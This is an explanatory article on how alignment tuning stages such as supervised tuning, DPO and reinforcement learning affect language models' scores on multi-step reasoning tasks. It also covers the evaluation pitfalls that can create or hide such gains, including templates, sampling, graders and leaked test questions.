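# Why alignment tuning improves performance on multi-step tasks, and when it does not

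## Base, instruct and chat models, and what multi-step tasks require

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, which produces a base model. Alignment tuning is all the later training that shapes how the model responds. It uses example answers, judgements of which answer is better, and answers that a program can check.

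Tuned models usually outperform their base models on problems that take several dependent steps, such as arithmetic word problems or searches with tools, but sometimes they do worse. Explaining either result requires knowing what the tuning changed and what makes these problems hard.

### One word problem, three models

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a word problem about how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 to make lunch and then bought 6 more.

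A base model treats the question as text to continue, and the most likely continuation depends on where similar questions appear in its training data. Worksheets often follow a question with another problem, so the model may write one. Quiz pages may list four answer options, and homework forums may give a solution. A base model can write the correct answer, but it isn't trained specifically to do so.

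Base models vary considerably in how often they answer a question rather than merely continue the text. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 competition maths questions with no formatting around them, and had another model judge which of the two each response did. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time, which Liu and colleagues tentatively attribute to question-and-answer text in the pretraining data. A model labelled "base" may therefore already have been trained on examples of answering questions or following instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data and checkpoints (saved intermediate versions). Their base training has a middle stage that includes instructions and worked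 reasoning.

Users usually get an answer from a base model by few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples before the question so that the most likely continuation is a solution in the same form. The form of the examples can change the answer. In a demonstration by Wei and colleagues, the model incorrectly answered that a cafeteria had 27 apples when the examples gave only final answers. With examples that included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

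An instruct model needs no examples in its prompt. Its developers trained it on instructions paired with good responses, so the most likely continuation of a bare question is a response. Many of the training responses show their working, so the model tends to write out the two sums before the 9. A chat model behaves much the same way in a conversation. It can handle a follow-up about buying 8 apples instead of 6, tends to add a friendly line, and stops at the end of its turn.

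The turns reach the model through a chat template, a fixed scheme for converting messages into one string of tokens. Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning* explains that the template tags each message with a role (system for standing instructions, user for queries, assistant for replies) and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that whatever comes next is a reply. The template can greatly affect a model's score. Liu and colleagues tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths benchmarks, changing the template but not the weights. It averaged 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with the one that DeepSeek's researchers wrote for their R1-Zero model.

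### The training stages and their objectives

Pretraining minimises the next-token loss. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … this is

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

so the model pays for each token according to how little probability it gave that token beforehand. Every token counts alike, whether it belongs to a question, an answer or an advertisement.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, keeps this loss but computes it only on the response. For a prompt x and a response y, the loss is

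−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Developers mask the prompt, so the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. It still learns by imitating text one token at a time, so a wrong final number adds about as much to the loss as any other unlikely token, even though it makes the solution wrong.

Preference tuning scores whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model that predicts which one people prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

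E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The KL term measures how far π's probabilities have drifted from π_ref's, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. According to Liu and colleagues, the penalty is used because the reward model learned from the starting model's responses, and its scores are reliable only for responses similar to those. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same aim but trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

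Reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with a program. A response typically earns 1 if its final answer matches the key or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. The program does not become less reliable as the model drifts, so developers often remove the drift penalty by setting β to zero. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 had no such penalty, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Because the reward covers only what the program checks, a response to the apples problem with nonsensical reasoning but a final answer of 9 would earn full marks.

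These stages have no standard order. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 went through supervised tuning, DPO and then RLVR, while Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO and a further alignment stage at the end. One line of Olmo 3 models, called RL-Zero, skips the supervised and preference stages. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) leaves reinforcement learning against a learned reward model until last, which gives the model less time to exploit the reward model's flaws. The first open recipes focused on instruction tuning alone, as *Tulu 3* (2024) reports.

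Commercial "instruct" and "chat" models usually combine several of these stages, and their developers seldom release the intermediate versions, so the label on a finished model does not identify which stage caused a gain. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model scored 6.7% on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, after supervised tuning, 23.5% after DPO and 44.3% after reinforcement learning. Anyone who compared only the base model with the finished one might credit instruction tuning with the final score, although 37.6 points of it came from the later stages. The supervised stage does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning either, because Ettinger and colleagues began it from a checkpoint that they had already trained on long reasoning traces. In a trial on an intermediate version, this head start raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8,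 although the model's answers no longer contained any such traces.

### What makes a task multi-step

A task is multi-step when its later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. The apples problem has two steps, and a model that writes 23 − 20 = 4 and then correctly adds 6 will get 10 instead of 9. Ten unrelated sums on a worksheet are not a multi-step task in this sense, because an error in one doesn't affect the others.

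When later steps depend on earlier ones, small error rates compound. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and the model never repairs a mistake. Its chance of finishing t steps without error is pᵗ. For ten steps, that chance is about 60% if p is 95% and about 82% if p is 98%.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
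| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for task length. Success falls to a rate s at ln s / ln p steps, where p is the accuracy per step. For a 50% success rate, that is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%. Tuning that makes each step slightly more reliable can therefore seem to make little difference on short questions but a large one on long questions. A slight loss of accuracy per step is magnified in the same way.

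The formula is crude, and its result depends on what counts as a step. The AI researcher Yann LeCun applied it to single tokens, arguing that if each has an error probability e, a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors do not compound uniformly across tokens. If they did, generating several solutions and taking the most common answer would not help, but it does help on reasoning problems.

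Reasoning steps are a better unit than tokens, but they are not independent either. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words with integer values and, at each turn, one word whose value the model had to add to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and the facts, so the task tested only execution. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. So the real decline can be steeper than pᵗ. Errors in the history did not have this effect on Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on, which were trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before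 answering.

Error correction has the opposite effect. If a model notices and repairs a share q of its wrong steps before moving on, its effective accuracy per step becomes p + (1 − p)q. A model at 95% that repairs three of every five mistakes has an effective accuracy of 98%, and its ten-step success rises from 60% to 82%, even though its first attempts at each step are no more accurate. Checking can also introduce errors. If the same model spoils 3% of its correct steps by "fixing" them, its effective accuracy drops back to about 95%, which removes nearly all of the benefit.

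The size of q in practice is uncertain. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 open models without special reasoning training, planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own half-finished answer. On average, accuracy was 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of the gap, so the models were often able to correct the error but did not. Tsui traces this to the tuning data. In common instruction-tuning sets, the median response contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while in two sets generated by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Planted errors probably make the problem look easier than it is, because models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they had made on their own when Tsui presented those mistakes as someone else's.

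A more capable model does not necessarily have a higher q, either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5, right 66% of the time, repaired 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model, right 94% of the time, repaired 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer but deeper mistakes. If neither model changed any correct answers to wrong ones, self-correction would add about nine percentage points to the weaker model's accuracy and one to the stronger model's.

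### Written steps, decoding and repeated attempts

A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. Wei and colleagues prompted models to write these steps by including worked examples, usually eight, in the prompt. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. It had little effect on single-step problems or slightly lowered the score.

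Two of their control experiments help to explain the gain. In one, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, which gave it extra tokens but no content. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as answering directly, so the benefit seems to come from the content of steps written before the answer. Each written result becomes input for the next step, so the model does not have to compute the whole chain internally. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 could not combine more than about six numbers in one turn without written steps, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100.

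Written steps are weaker evidence of good reasoning than they appear. Sebastian Raschka warns in *instruct tuning vs tool use vs reasoning training* that a model can imitate the look of a worked solution while making an early error. When Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led to wrong answers, they judged 46% almost correct and found major errors in the rest. They also presumed that their GPT-3 models were versions OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions, so not all of this early evidence concerns base models.

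A model's output also depends on the decoding rule, which selects each token using the probabilities the network assigns to every possible token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which gives essentially the same text on every run. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. The choice of rule can distort comparisons. If a base model's most probable continuation of the apples problem is another word problem, the model scores zero under greedy decoding, even if a correct solution was almost as probable.

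Sampling also allows several attempts at one problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) counts a problem as solved at pass@k if any of k samples passes the tests, and pass@1 is the ordinary success rate of one attempt. Drawing exactly k samples gives a noisy figure, so evaluators draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

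where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. Evaluators then average the result over all problems. It is common to sample at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for larger k, as *Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?* (2024) notes, because varied attempts are worth more when only one has to succeed.

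A model that gets 3 of 10 samples right on every problem has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@5 of 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. A second model that always solves three problems in ten and never solves the others has a pass@1 and a pass@5 of 30%. A user who has one attempt per problem and no way to check the answer would see the same average accuracy from both models.

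## Comparing a base model with its tuned versions

Ideally, a comparison of a base model with its tuned version would change only the weights. In practice, the test has to change too, because the two models need different prompts and give answers of different lengths and formats. A poor choice of prompt, sampling settings or grader can create or hide a difference in measured performance.

### Checkpoints and prompts

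The tuned model must have started from the exact base checkpoint it is compared with. Version names are a poor guide to this. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers took the Apertus 1.0 base model, pretrained it on about 4 trillion more tokens and then tuned the result. On the GSM8K word problems, the 1.0 base model scored 47.2%, the 1.5 base model 66.2% and the tuned 1.5 model 78.5%. Someone who compared the tuned model with the older base would attribute 31.3 points to tuning instead of 12.3.

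The same mistake is possible within one version, because developers often save several base checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model averaged 23.5 on maths after its main pretraining, 59.8 after the middle stage and 54.4 after training on long documents. Someone who measured the effect of tuning from the first checkpoint would wrongly attribute to it about 31 points that the model gained before tuning. Measuring from the last checkpoint also has a drawback, because it leaves out whatever the instructions and worked reasoning in the middle stage contributed.

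Each model then needs a suitable prompt. For multiple-choice questions, *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) used the same opening instructions throughout, but gave base models a statement to complete and tuned models a direct question, in their own chat template if they had one. Identical wording would test one of the two models on text it was not trained to handle. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models, deliberately used one prompt for all of them and acknowledged that this could put the tuned ones at a disadvantage. A follow-up therefore gave 21 tuned models the passages as questions, using each model's own template. A prompt that doesn't suit the base model inflates the benefit of tuning. In the template test by Liu and colleagues, an unsuitable template reduced a base model's score to zero, so a tuned model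 that handled the template would have appeared to owe its entire score to tuning.

Testing both models zero-shot (with no solved examples in the prompt) and few-shot is also worthwhile. With only a zero-shot test, a base model can score poorly because it doesn't treat the prompt as a question to answer, even if it could solve the problem. Using only a few-shot test hides a real benefit of tuning, since users can type a bare question into a tuned model. Xu and colleagues warn that the default settings of common testing software suit base models, because few-shot prompts, greedy decoding and tight output limits all lower the scores of tuned models, especially those that reason at length.

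### Sampling, length limits and noise

Both models should get the same number of attempts per problem, and their temperatures should be chosen by the same search on problems outside the test. The number of attempts alone can reverse a result. Xu and colleagues report that the final Apertus 1.5 8B model scored 68.8% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, in their release evaluation and 85.5% in their stage-by-stage evaluation. The base model scored 81.8%, so tuning either lowered the score by 13 points or raised it by about 4. The scores probably differ because the two higher ones were measured with several attempts per problem, while the release score is pass@1.

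Length limits matter just as much. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small reasoning model, tested each tuning stage at two context lengths. On one competition-maths benchmark, DPO lowered the score by 2.27 points with a 64,000-token context but raised it by 7.67 points with 128,000. Reinforcement learning, the next stage, raised the score by 10.60 points at the shorter length and lowered it by 1.99 at the longer. Someone who tested only at the shorter length would therefore credit reinforcement learning with the whole improvement, although at the longer length the improvement came from DPO. The likely explanation is that the DPO model wrote longer solutions, which the shorter limit cut off, and reinforcement learning then taught it to finish within the limit. The server settings also differed between the two sets of runs, so length may not explain all of the reversal.

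Some gaps are only noise. Suppose that, out of n problems, the tuned model alone solves b and the base model alone solves c. The gap is (b − c)/n, and when it is small its standard error is about

√(b + c) / n.

On a 500-problem test, if the tuned model solves 40 problems that the base model misses and misses 30 that the base model solves, it leads by 2 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is weak evidence that the models differ. On AIME, which has 30 problems, one problem is worth 3.3 points. The 8B Apertus model's score on AIME 2024 with thinking on fell from 3.3% to 0.0% after reinforcement learning, a loss of one problem. Xu and colleagues averaged eight runs for their headline AIME figures. This reduces the randomness from sampling, but the 30 problems are still not representative of mathematics.

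### Graders and leaked test questions

A grader is the program or model that decides whether an answer is right. Graders often mishandle answer format, which tuning changes. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and noticed early on that models were losing marks for correct multiple-choice answers in the wrong format. Small models and medically tuned ones made these format errors most, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. The revised grader accepts the option's letter, its text or both, and ignores capitalization, punctuation and spacing. Evaluators can find such problems by reading a sample of the answers marked wrong, from both the base and tuned models, before trusting the total scores.

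Tuning data can also contain the test questions. The simplest check is to search for them. *Rufus-Air* reports doing this for its supervised data. Xu and colleagues dropped the first problem of AIME 2026 from one experiment because it appears in DAPO-Math-17k, a public training set they had used. But a search for matching text can miss reworded questions, so it helps to test both models on new or altered problems too. If the tuned model's lead disappears on those problems, leaked test questions are one possible explanation.

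A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares an OLMo 2 model exposed to chosen material with a control that was not. Both go through the same supervised, DPO and RLVR stages, so any difference at the end comes from the exposure. This takes more compute because it requires tuning two models.

Training on a benchmark's official practice problems is legitimate, but it limits what we can conclude from a higher score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that its developers trained the 32-billion-parameter model by RLVR on GSM8K and MATH problems to raise its scores on those benchmarks. A higher GSM8K score after that training is good evidence that the model improved at grade-school word problems, but much weaker evidence that it improved at planning or search.

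### Eight pairs on four benchmarks

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the view that tuning helps. It compares eight base models with their tuned versions, from Qwen3-0.6B to the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2. It measures pass@20 on GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 harder maths problems), MedCalc (clinical calculations from patient notes) and Math-Perturb Hard (MATH problems altered so that a memorised method no longer works).

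The table gives the tuned model's score minus the base model's, in percentage points.

| Pair | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, 8 examples | MATH-500, standard grader | MATH-500, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.66 | +2.57 | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | −14.48 | −3.18 | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama3-3B | +5.15 | +7.35 | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −29.72 | +3.11 | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −30.70 | +1.21 | −10.8 | −0.8 |
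| Llama3-70B | −32.67 | −3.86 | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −26.69 | −1.29 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | −31.23 | −2.05 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

On GSM8K without examples, the base model scored higher than its tuned version in seven of the eight pairs. The largest gap was for Llama3-70B, whose base version solved 90.82% of problems and tuned version 58.15%. With eight worked examples, the same two models scored 95.37% and 91.51%, and neither kind of model led consistently across the pairs. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models, unlike base models, depend on examples to reason well.

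On MATH-500, Llama3-3B solved 29.0% of the problems before tuning and 67.2% after. SmolLM-3B gained 14.2 points, but Kimi-K2, whose base model already solved 93.8%, gained almost nothing.

The MATH-500 results also depend heavily on the grader. Under the standard grader, which compares answers by fixed rules, the tuned Qwen3-14B scored 78.0%, which was 10.8 points (54 problems) below its base model's 88.8%. When Math-Verify, a different automatic checker, graded the same outputs, the tuned model's score rose to 84.4% and the base model's fell to 85.2%, leaving a gap of 0.8 points (four problems).

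Both graders make mistakes. When Munjal and colleagues read some of the disputed answers, they found that Math-Verify had rejected an answer of 1/4 because it was written with `\dfrac` and the answer key used `\frac`. Both graders rejected a plain "C" where the key had a formatted "(C)".

On MedCalc, with an instruction to think step by step but no examples, the base model outscored its tuned version in six of the eight pairs, including by 6.78 points for Llama3-70B and 6.11 for Kimi-K2. With one example, it did so in seven. The tuned Kimi-K2 scored 94.20% on MATH-500 but 76.34% on the altered problems in Math-Perturb Hard, and the tuned Llama3-70B fell from 59.80% to 22.22%. Munjal and colleagues take these drops as a sign that the benefits of tuning are brittle. But they give no base-model scores on the altered problems, so base models may have fallen just as far.

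### How far these results can be trusted

This study sampled the base and tuned models differently. Base models used CoT-decoding, which starts each attempt with a different first word or symbol, so their 20 attempts varied. Tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which makes 20 attempts nearly identical. If a model has a 15% chance of solving each problem and its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in 20 tries 96% of the time, but the extra attempts add almost nothing if it repeats the same answer. So pass@20 here comes close to comparing the best of 20 base answers with a single tuned answer. Researchers disagree about what pass@k measures even when the sampling is equal, and Munjal and colleagues leave the test with identical sampling to future work.

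Sampling can't explain the whole zero-shot gap on GSM8K, though, because the gap nearly closed when the prompt included examples. The answer format is a likely cause of the rest. Tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format, which a program then repaired and read. Base models could write freely, and a small language model picked out their answers. The tuned scores also look like a poor measure of arithmetic. Without examples, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B solved 84.84% of GSM8K, while the tuned Kimi-K2, which is more than a thousand times larger, solved 67.63%. Kimi-K2 could probably already do the arithmetic, and the eight examples that raised its score to 95.83% may have shown it how to lay out the answer.

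A more basic problem is that the MedCalc table probably contains copying errors. The base rows for SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B agree to two decimal places in six of the seven categories and differ by less than a point in the seventh. The models are unrelated, and their base versions scored 72.0% and 29.0% on MATH-500. They are also the only two base models whose MedCalc scores fell when the prompt included an example, each by more than 15 points. In addition, the one-example row for the Qwen3-0.6B base model matches the zero-shot row for the Qwen3-8B base model in every category. The two largest MedCalc deficits with the step-by-step prompt and no examples were 33.14 points for Llama3-3B and 22.63 for SmolLM-3B, and neither should be used as evidence until someone reruns the base models.

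The other MedCalc rows may be accurate, but they reflect the unequal sampling. Base models led in all eight pairs on the "risk" and "diagnosis" questions. The answers to these questions are usually small whole numbers from a clinical checklist, so 20 varied guesses will often include the right one. The tiny Qwen3-0.6B base model scored 93.33% on diagnosis, well above both versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. On laboratory calculations, which are harder to guess, the tuned Kimi-K2 beat its base model by 10.70 points.

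The finding that holds up best goes against the paper's main argument. Although the sampling favoured base models, tuning more than doubled Llama3-3B's score on MATH-500 under the standard grader and raised it by 30.6 points under the other. Part of the measured gain could come from the small model that extracted the base model's answers, if it mangled mathematical notation, but it would have had to lose a great many correct answers to explain the whole gain.

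### Comparisons that favour tuned models

In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) avoided the format problem by reading the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters instead of extracting answers from written text. They asked about the make-up of the US population, for instance how likely a person of a given age, sex and income is to have diabetes, and compared the models' probabilities with survey data. Across 94 such tasks, the tuned model did as well as its base model or better in all five families. Scores fell on some individual tasks, mainly for DeepSeek and Gemma 3, and were low everywhere. Plečko and colleagues conclude that tuning makes no substantial difference. Because the questions need no written steps, the results are better evidence that tuning left this knowledge intact than that it helps with long problems.

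Warner and colleagues found that further medical tuning usually helped. The win rate against the other models in the test rose from 0.321 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.378 for its medical version, and from 0.461 to 0.502 for the 27B pair. The result for a third pair, Ling Flash 2.0 and AntAngelMed, is less clear. Their win rates were 0.517 and 0.552 in the main comparison, but 0.487 and 0.489 in another table in the same paper. Versions trained to reason at length also generally beat the ordinary instruct versions, except in the Ministral family, where they did worse on almost every dataset. Nearly all of these comparisons start from a model that had already had some alignment tuning, so they test whether more tuning helps and don't show how a raw base model would have done.

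Tuning can also improve performance on one task and worsen it on another, so an average over both can hide the two effects. Across the six model families in *Represented but misread*, tuning on average made models worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The same kind of tuning corrected answers about whether negated statements were true. Several base models had got these wrong even though their internal states distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

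### Scores after each stage

Developers who publish a checkpoint after every stage make a cleaner comparison possible. Two neighbouring tuned checkpoints can take the same prompts, template and grader, so the difference between them is mostly due to the stage in between. Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 established this kind of reporting, and Apertus 1.5 is a recent and unusually complete example. Its last stage, SDPO, aligns the 8B model with a published charter of values. These are the scores after each stage, with thinking off:

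| Model and stage | GSM8K | MATH | ACPBench (planning) | BBH (mixed reasoning) | BFCL v3 (tool use) | Average, development set | Average, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, supervised tuning | 77.0 | 35.2 | 26.1 | 67.9 | 32.2 | 47.3 | 48.2 |
| 8B, + reinforcement learning | 79.5 | 39.7 | 31.2 | 69.1 | 39.8 | 49.3 | 50.2 |
| 8B, + DPO | 80.7 | 44.6 | 37.9 | 71.1 | 52.9 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
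| 8B, + SDPO | 78.6 | 41.4 | 37.1 | 68.2 | 48.2 | 55.0 | 51.7 |
| 70B, supervised tuning | 78.6 | 38.0 | 38.3 | 72.4 | 43.3 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| 70B, + reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 45.8 | 49.7 | 75.2 | 43.5 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| 70B, + DPO | 84.8 | 52.8 | 63.6 | 66.7 | 56.0 | 61.2 | 56.4 |

Reinforcement learning improved scores on every multi-step benchmark in the table at both model sizes, although the gain in tool use at 70B was only 0.2 points. DPO raised MATH scores about as much as reinforcement learning did, and planning scores more, but it lowered the 70B model's BBH score by 8.5 points. SDPO lowered the 8B model's scores on all five multi-step benchmarks, including by 3.2 points on MATH and 4.7 on tool use. The 8B model's development average still rose slightly because it includes tests of chat quality and agreement with the charter, so the average does not show the decline on multi-step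 tasks.

Scores on the held-out benchmarks, which the developers never used to choose checkpoints, rose by 3.5 points for the 8B model and 3.2 for the 70B, compared with 7.7 and 9.0 on the development benchmarks. Some of that difference may come from fitting the recipe to the development benchmarks, but the two sets also cover different skills, so the difference doesn't measure overfitting alone.

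Stage-by-stage scores also have limits. The comparison between the base model and the supervised one is the least reliable, because the prompt usually changes along with the weights. A stage's contribution also depends on the training before it. DPO followed reinforcement learning in Apertus 1.5 but preceded it in Olmo 3, so the two DPO gains are not directly comparable. The choice of benchmarks can also hide losses. The summary table in *Rufus-Air* has a row for each checkpoint, but it reports each stage's change on the benchmarks that the stage targets, so it would not show a loss on other benchmarks. To show that a stage is necessary, developers would have to repeat the later training without it.

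### What open-weight pairs can show about commercial models

Almost all of this evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. The leading commercial developers sell access to tuned models but rarely release the base versions, so outsiders cannot run the comparison on them. OpenAI made a rare exception when it published GPT-4's exam scores from before and after tuning. Open developers sometimes withhold base models too. Plečko and colleagues had to leave Phi-4 out of their paired test because Microsoft had not released its base model over safety concerns.

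Open models are less capable than closed ones, but the gap is not enormous. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four highest-scoring models on one broad index in September 2026 were closed and the next four were open, with open models about four months behind on average. The models whose training pipelines best let researchers isolate causes are further behind. With thinking on, the 8B Apertus model solved 22.9% of AIME 2024, while the 7B Olmo 3 Think model solved 74.2%. Both are far smaller than a leading commercial system.

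The gain from tuning one model is a poor guide to the gain from tuning another. Tuning added 38.2 points on MATH-500 for Llama3-3B and 0.4 for Kimi-K2, but the Kimi-K2 base model had only 6.2 points left to gain. Its small gain does not show that tuning stops helping strong models. Testing that would require a harder benchmark. Differences in tuning recipe may matter more than differences in model size, since commercial developers use private data and disclose little about how much reinforcement learning they do.

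Mechanisms are more likely than specific numbers to carry over from one model to another. A strict answer format or a short token limit can distort any model's score, and an evaluator can check for both without access to a base version. But showing that tuning gave a particular commercial model its ability on long tasks, or reduced that ability, requires scores from before and after tuning, which only the developer can produce.

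## Testing whether the base model already has the ability

Tuning may improve performance by changing how a model usually answers more than what it can do. On this account, a base model could solve the apples problem by writing out two sums, but it tends to write a number straight away, and tuning makes it write the sums first. If so, researchers should be able to get much of the gain without training, by changing the prompt or the rule for choosing tokens.

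### Asking for steps

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer, let the model continue, and then used a second prompt to get the final number. The prompts contained no solved examples. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, this raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7%. On two sets of problems that don't need several steps, the sentence made little difference.

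This well-known result is not about a base model. Text-davinci-002 is an InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions, so the result mainly shows that a tuned model of 2022 still tended to blurt out answers. But Kojima and colleagues tested untuned models too. These are the MultiArith scores, in per cent:

| Model | Tuned? | No request for steps | "Let's think step by step" | Eight worked examples |
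|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | No | 3.3 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| PaLM 540B | No | 25.5 | 66.1 | not reported |
| text-davinci-001 | Yes | 8.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | Yes | 17.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a prompt can work on a base model. It raised PaLM's accuracy on MultiArith by 40.6 points, although PaLM had no instruction tuning. On GSM8K, PaLM's gain (from 12.5% to 43.0%) was almost the same as that of the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 (from 10.4% to 40.7%).

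GPT-3 gained much less from the sentence, but worked examples raised its score to 44.3%, higher than text-davinci-001 scored with the same examples. GPT-3 could evidently write useful steps more often than it did when given only the request. Much of text-davinci-001's advantage therefore seems to be that it responds to a request. This doesn't fully explain text-davinci-002's advantage, because it was still far ahead of GPT-3 when both models had examples. Kojima and colleagues point out that little is public about these models' training data, so the differences between them may not come from tuning alone.

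*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer pair of models, Gemma-2-9B and its tuned version. The base model solved 50% of GSM8K problems without examples and 76% with three worked examples, compared with 86.5% for the tuned version. The base model answered only 50 questions, so its score with examples has a standard error of about six points. Even with the examples, none of its GSM8K answers contained three or more numbered steps, so the examples improved its accuracy more than its format.

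Worked examples have a drawback as a test of existing ability because they also show the model how to solve the problem. A short phrase provides less guidance, but accuracy depends on its wording. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 77.3% when prompted with "First," 57.5% with "Let's think" and 13.1% with "It's a beautiful day".

The effect of a phrase also depends on what accompanied it in the training data. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the data for Olmo 3's middle training stage, then trained the 7B model on 10 billion tokens of it. With the instruction "Think duck duck goose", this model solved 17% of MATH-500, compared with 6% for a model trained on the unedited data. It did about as well with "Think step by step" (15%). So a sensible phrase may fail because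 the training data never paired it with worked solutions.

Very small models gained little or nothing from the request. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM went from 2.1% to 2.4% on GSM8K. The smallest InstructGPT model didn't benefit either, despite its tuning, and its score on MultiArith fell from 3.7% to 2.0%.

### Branching on the first token

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, left out the request altogether. Their prompt is the question with "Q:" before it and "A:" after it, since a base model might otherwise just continue the question. Their method, CoT-decoding, has four steps:

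1. Take the ten tokens that the model considers most probable as the first token of the answer.
2. Continue from each of them by greedy decoding, which gives ten complete responses.
3. Find the final answer in each response (for a maths problem, usually the last number) and calculate how strongly the model preferred it to the alternatives.
4. Return the answer with the strongest preference.

The measure of preference is the margin between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. For response k, whose answer has n tokens, it is

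Δₖ = (1/n) Σ [p₁(t) − p₂(t)],

where p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the highest and second-highest probabilities at answer token t. If the answer is 60 and the model splits it into "6" and "0", the margin is the average for those two tokens. Nothing in the calculation uses the correct answer.

In one of their examples, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price. Eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3 come to $64. With greedy decoding, PaLM-2 Large answered "$60.00", with a margin of 0.029. Several other first tokens also led to 60 without any working, with margins below 0.06. But the tenth-ranked first token began a response that calculated the full price of 80, subtracted a discount of 16 and reached 64, with a margin of 0.994. After the working, the model gave nearly all the probability to 64, whereas 60 was only slightly more likely than the alternatives when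 the model answered directly.

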